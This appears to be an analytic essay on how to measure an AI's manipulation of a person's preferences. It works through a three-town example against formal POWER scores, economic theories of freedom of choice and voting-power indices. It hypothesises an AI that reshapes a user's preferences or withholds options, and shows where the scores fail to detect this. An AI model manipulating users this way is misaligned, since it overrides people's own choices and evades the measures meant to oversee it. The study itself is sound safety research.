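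In a different case, a friend takes her sailing, she comes to love the sea, and she moves to B, which is on the coast. Better information doesn't help here, because she was not wrong about anything beforehand. She is glad that her friend asked her along, but her starting goal still scores the move at 0.3 instead of 0.9. If the designer uses her later goal instead, the measure stops counting the friend's influence as a loss, but it also stops counting the AI's.

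The problem arises even if nobody influences her. Suppose all three towns are open, the AI does nothing, and her goals change over the years until they are unrelated to her old ones. She then picks the best town by her new goals, which is worth 1/2 on average by her old ones. She therefore gets the same score as someone whose mind an AI has completely controlled.

Comparing her score with a no-action baseline avoids attributing this loss to the AI, because her score would have been 1/2 without the AI too. But the comparison also fails to detect manipulation. If the AI steers her to B before her goals have had time to change by themselves, her score is again 1/2, the same as the baseline.

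So the designer has to choose which self's goals matter, as with the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, because the numbers don't determine this. The choice matters more if a system is trained to raise the score than if the score is only used to monitor it. An AI trained to protect her starting goal would have a reason to keep her away from the friend with the boat.

### Two gaps in the scores

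The AI's POWER depends on how finely the designer divides the woman's states of mind. So far, the AI's goals have concerned only the town. Suppose they can also concern what she likes, and that each combination of town and preferences gets its own independent reward. With control over the menu and her ranking, the AI then has these figures:

| What the AI's goals distinguish | Lasting results it can bring about | AI's POWER |
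|---|---|---|
| Town | 3 | 0.75 |
| Town and her favorite town | 9 | 0.90 |
| Town and her full ranking | 12 | 0.92 |
| Town, full ranking, and whether she holds it firmly or loosely | 24 | 0.96 |

The third row has 12 results because three towns can be ranked in six ways, and under each ranking the AI can get her to either of her top two choices. It can't get her to her last choice, because a town she prefers is always available.

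The AI can do the same things in every row. If it controlled only the menu, its POWER would be 2/3 in every row, because her ranking would never vary. Control over her preferences therefore adds from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on how the designer describes those preferences. One remedy is to give similar states of mind similar rewards, so that splitting one state into two adds little to POWER. But then the designer must decide which states of mind are similar.

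Political scientists have found the same difficulty in measures of voting power in the European Union. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices in the European Union*, object that these measures treat all possible states of the world as equally likely, which makes their conclusions depend heavily on how the analyst divides the world into states.

Her own POWER has a different gap because it ignores which town she loses. It is 2/3 whether the AI withholds C, her favorite, or B, which she would never have chosen. For someone known to rank C over A over B, with values drawn as before, the expected values are 3/4 for C, 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B. Losing C lowers the value she can expect from 3/4 to 1/2, while losing A or B leaves it at 3/4. The average over the three possible losses is (1/2 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 2/3, so her POWER is correct for someone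 whose ranking is unknown, but the correct value for her is either 1/2 or 3/4, depending on the town she loses.

The starting-goal score has the same gap because it also averages over all the goals she might have started with. Using her actual ranking would close the gap, but then an AI could take away A and B without changing her score. She might object that she had been left with no choice, even though she got the town she wanted.

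### Counting options as a theory of freedom

Economists who study freedom of choice have asked when one menu gives a person more freedom than another. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) shows that the only ranking that satisfies three plausible conditions is by the number of options on each menu.

Their first condition is that all menus with a single option give equal freedom, since none offers a choice. The second is that two options give more freedom than either alone. The last is that adding the same new option to two menus does not change which gives more freedom.

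In the example, being limited to A gives as much freedom as being limited to C. Adding B to both shows that the menu of A and B gives as much freedom as the menu of B and C. Losing C, her favorite town, therefore reduces her freedom as much as losing A. Repeating these steps extends the result to menus of any size. With independent and identically distributed rewards, POWER ranks menus in the same order, although each further option adds less than the one before.

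Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting "naive". Anyone who rejects the result has to reject one of the conditions. The last condition is open to doubt if options can resemble each other. If A and B are neighboring suburbs with the same shops and schools, B adds less variety to a menu that already contains A than to a menu that contains only C. The first condition is open to doubt if you think a person who can live only in a town she loves is freer than one who can live only in a town she hates.

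The philosopher Ian Carter argues that the problem comes from treating freedom and freedom of choice as the same thing. On his account, a person can have freedom without freedom of choice, and one can increase without the other. If only C is open, the woman is free to live there but has no choice of town. The first condition is then easier to accept, because it means only that she has no freedom of choice and doesn't settle what else she is free to do.

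### Flexibility for tastes one does not yet have

Another tradition starts from the person's own reasons for keeping options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. In Ahn and Sarver's (2013) example, a person who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak for dinner may prefer a restaurant that serves both.

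Kreps assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any part of it. He also assumes that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu brings none either. He proves that people whose choices fit these assumptions act as if they value a menu M at

V(M) = Σ max U(x, s),

where s is a possible future taste, the maximum is over the items x in M, and the sum is over all the tastes they may turn out to have. The utilities U include the weight of each taste.

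Apart from scaling, this has the same form as POWER for lasting outcomes. Both take the value of the best available option under each possible goal, then add or average over the goals. The researcher chooses the distribution of goals in POWER, whereas the possible tastes and their weights in Kreps's theory are whatever explains the person's own choices between menus. If the woman would never give up anything to keep B available, her sum needs no taste that favors B, and losing B does not lower it.

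These choices don't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. If one taste becomes half as likely and everything is worth twice as much under it, its contribution to V stays the same. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard formulas of this kind therefore can't separate tastes from beliefs about them. He separates the two by letting people's choices of menu depend on observable circumstances. Ahn and Sarver instead combine the choice of menu with the choices people later make from it. If people foresee their later choices correctly, the two sets of choices together identify both the probability and the strength of each taste.

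Kreps's formula values each future choice by the taste the person has at that time. This is sensible for dinner, where neither appetite deserves more weight, but it also gives full weight to a manipulated taste. If the woman expects the AI to make her love B, the formula counts the pleasure she will take in B toward the value of a menu that includes it. She may not foresee the change at all, and Ahn and Sarver also describe people who completely overlook a taste they later have.

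Someone who does foresee an unwelcome change may prefer a smaller menu, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food. Her request violates Kreps's first assumption, because for her the full menu is worse than part of it. Under Pattanaik and Xu's ranking, the smaller menu gives her less freedom. That may describe her options correctly, but it is a bad guide for an assistant that is supposed to help her.

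### The contented slave

If freedom is the absence of obstacles to what a person wants, the person can become freer either by removing the obstacles or by giving up the wants. Isaiah Berlin, who had originally described freedom in roughly this way, saw that this definition would make a contented slave free. He concluded that options count even if the person has no wish to use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares these options to doors, so that this kind of liberty depends on how many are open.

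After the AI makes B the woman's favorite and offers it to her, she does very well on the satisfaction measure because she gets her first choice. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, would call this success, which he defines as getting what one wants. He defines power as the ability to force an outcome, and freedom as not being prevented from doing or having something. He writes that a slave whose preferences perfectly match his master's will always be successful but may be entirely powerless. He adds that a judgment of success has to consider where a want comes from. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint succeeds in staying alive, as he wants, but this is an odd kind of success.

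POWER meets Berlin's objection as long as the distribution of goals stays fixed, because the woman's POWER does not rise when she comes to like what the AI has planned for her. It does not fall either. Berlin's argument explains why a change in her wants should not make her freer, but it does not address whether such a change can make her less free.

Berlin used the term positive liberty for the view that a free person controls her own life. In the encyclopedia's image, she goes through the right doors for the right reasons. On this view, a woman who moves to B because an AI has rearranged her preferences is not acting freely, even if every town is open to her. Berlin distrusted the idea because rulers could claim to know people's real interests better than the people themselves did, and coerce them in the name of their own freedom. A designer who decides which of the woman's goals are really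 hers needs to answer the same objection.

Philip Pettit took Berlin's argument further than Berlin did. Pettit argued that if people can't make themselves free by adjusting their wants to the doors that are open, they also can't make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving the doors open. In both cases, they get what they want without the standing of a free person. Pettit concluded that freedom requires that nobody be able to close the doors at will, whether or not anyone does.

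POWER for several agents leaves this out, because it holds the other agents' strategies fixed. If the AI could withhold any town but at present withholds none, the woman's POWER is 3/4, the same as if it had no control. A measure in Pettit's spirit would instead ask how badly her starting goal could fare if the AI turned against her:

| AI's control | Her POWER | Starting goal, if the AI ignores what she wanted | Starting goal, if the AI is hostile |
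|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Menu | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Menu and ranking | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A hostile AI that controls the menu withholds her favorite town and leaves her with her second choice. If it also controls her ranking, it can make her want the town she originally liked least. The benevolent AI that always gives her the town she first wanted gets no credit in this column, because she still depends on its goodwill. Pettit would want this result. The drawback is that the column doesn't distinguish an AI that abuses its control from one that never would, and a teacher or doctor with great influence would also score badly.

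### Measuring autonomy

Some economists have tried to account for where a person's wants come from while still counting options. Bavetta and Guala (2003), in *Autonomy-freedom and deliberation*, propose measuring people's range of autonomous choices rather than their range of opportunities. *Measuring Autonomy Freedom* (2012) presents the same change as a way to fix the faults of simple counting, on the grounds that choice matters as a process through which people form their own preferences.

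One version counts an option only if it would be best under at least one preference that the person could form while aware of her opportunities. The woman might sincerely come to favor any of the three towns, so her count starts at 3. Losing a town lowers it to 2. If the AI then influences her so thoroughly that B is best under every preference she could still form, the count falls to 1. Under the rule k/(k + 1), these counts become 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, the same numbers as the starting-goal score.

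The two approaches can give different results in other cases. If she comes to love the sea on her friend's boat but could still be persuaded of the merits of the other towns, her count stays at 3, while the starting-goal score may treat the change as a loss. The count also stays at 2 if the AI has made B her favorite but she could still change her mind, so it detects only influence that closes off alternatives. This makes it an attractive way to distinguish the friend's influence from the AI's when the AI's influence is deep, but not when it is shallow but effective.

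This method does not fully solve the problem of learning. If every informed person would avoid C because the water is polluted, discovering the pollution reduces her count from 3 to 2, although she now understands her situation better. Somebody also has to decide which preferences she could form, and if the list includes every conceivable ranking, the method reduces to counting options.

### Whether a power index may use preferences

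Researchers who measure voting power have argued about the same choice more directly. In a chapter of Braham's thesis, he and Manfred Holler argue that if power is a person's ability to affect an outcome, a measure of it must not refer to that person's preferences about the outcome. They call this, with some irony, the core theorem of the measurement of power. They argue that power depends only on the game form, which lists the players, what each can do and what results, but not their preferences.

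In one example of the disputed cases, a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law, and it can make either province a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each province knows that the government can turn to the other, so each accepts an offer of almost nothing. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of power, counts how often a player's departure would make a winning coalition lose. It gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4. Critics of these indices respond that the provinces are practically powerless, since they would never refuse an offer.

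Braham and Holler reply that not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. Their example is Robinson Crusoe, stranded with a computer on which he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He dislikes Wagner and always reads. They say it would be absurd to conclude that he is unable to watch the opera. Power is a disposition, like solubility, and a grain of salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, the US Congress has the power to override a presidential veto even if the president never vetoes anything.

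Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, answer that Crusoe is a poor example because he is alone. In most political settings, what one player can bring about depends on how others act, and they act on what they want and what they expect the first player to want. They give the example of a couple on a first date. Whether the man can continue the evening over another drink depends on what the woman wants and what she believes he wants. His preferences therefore affect his options through her response to them.

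Napel and Widgrén agree with Braham and Holler that power concerns outcomes, not the utility people attach to them. They also criticize an earlier index, by Steunenberg and others, that interprets a player's average utility as power. Such an index is open to the objection about the contented slave. In *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011), Schmidtchen and Steunenberg defend the index as a way to include institutions, preferences and strategy in one analysis. Napel and Widgrén instead propose, in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), measuring how much the outcome would change if the player behaved differently.

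Napel and Widgrén have the better case on the AI's side of the example. The rules alone let an AI that controls the menu exclude one town, but not choose between the other two. It can choose between A and C only because of how the woman ranks them. Braham and Holler's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only the preferences of the player whose power is being measured. Braham and Holler explicitly leave open what part other players' preferences should play.

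The two sides' real disagreement is about her own power. Braham and Holler hold that she can still move to A after the AI has made her prefer B, so her power has not changed. They make an exception for phobias, because they think an option someone is truly unable to want should not count among the things that person can do. So if the AI gradually increases her aversion to A, her POWER remains at 2/3 until the aversion becomes a phobia, then drops to 1/2. Napel and Widgrén object to this kind of jump. They argue that a person who avoids elevators out of claustrophobia and one who avoids them for the exercise differ by degree, and that a measure should reflect this.

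Napel and Widgrén's approach can find that the woman has power or that she has none, depending on what the analyst varies. One option they describe is to hold everyone else's behavior fixed and look at what the player could bring about with any available action. The woman can still choose A or B, so by this test she has power. Another option is to change the player's preferences and let the others respond. If the woman had started out wanting A more strongly, the AI would have worked harder to persuade her, and she would still have ended up in B. Her starting preferences make no difference to the outcome, so by this test she has no power.

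Even Braham and Holler's account allows the second answer. They say a person has power over an outcome if, were she to want it, she would take an available action and the outcome would follow. They do not say when she has to want it. She gets A if she wants it at the moment of choice, but wanting it at the start is not enough, because the AI changes her mind before she can act. Without using her actual ranking, a measure can check whether each goal she might have started with would have changed where she lives.
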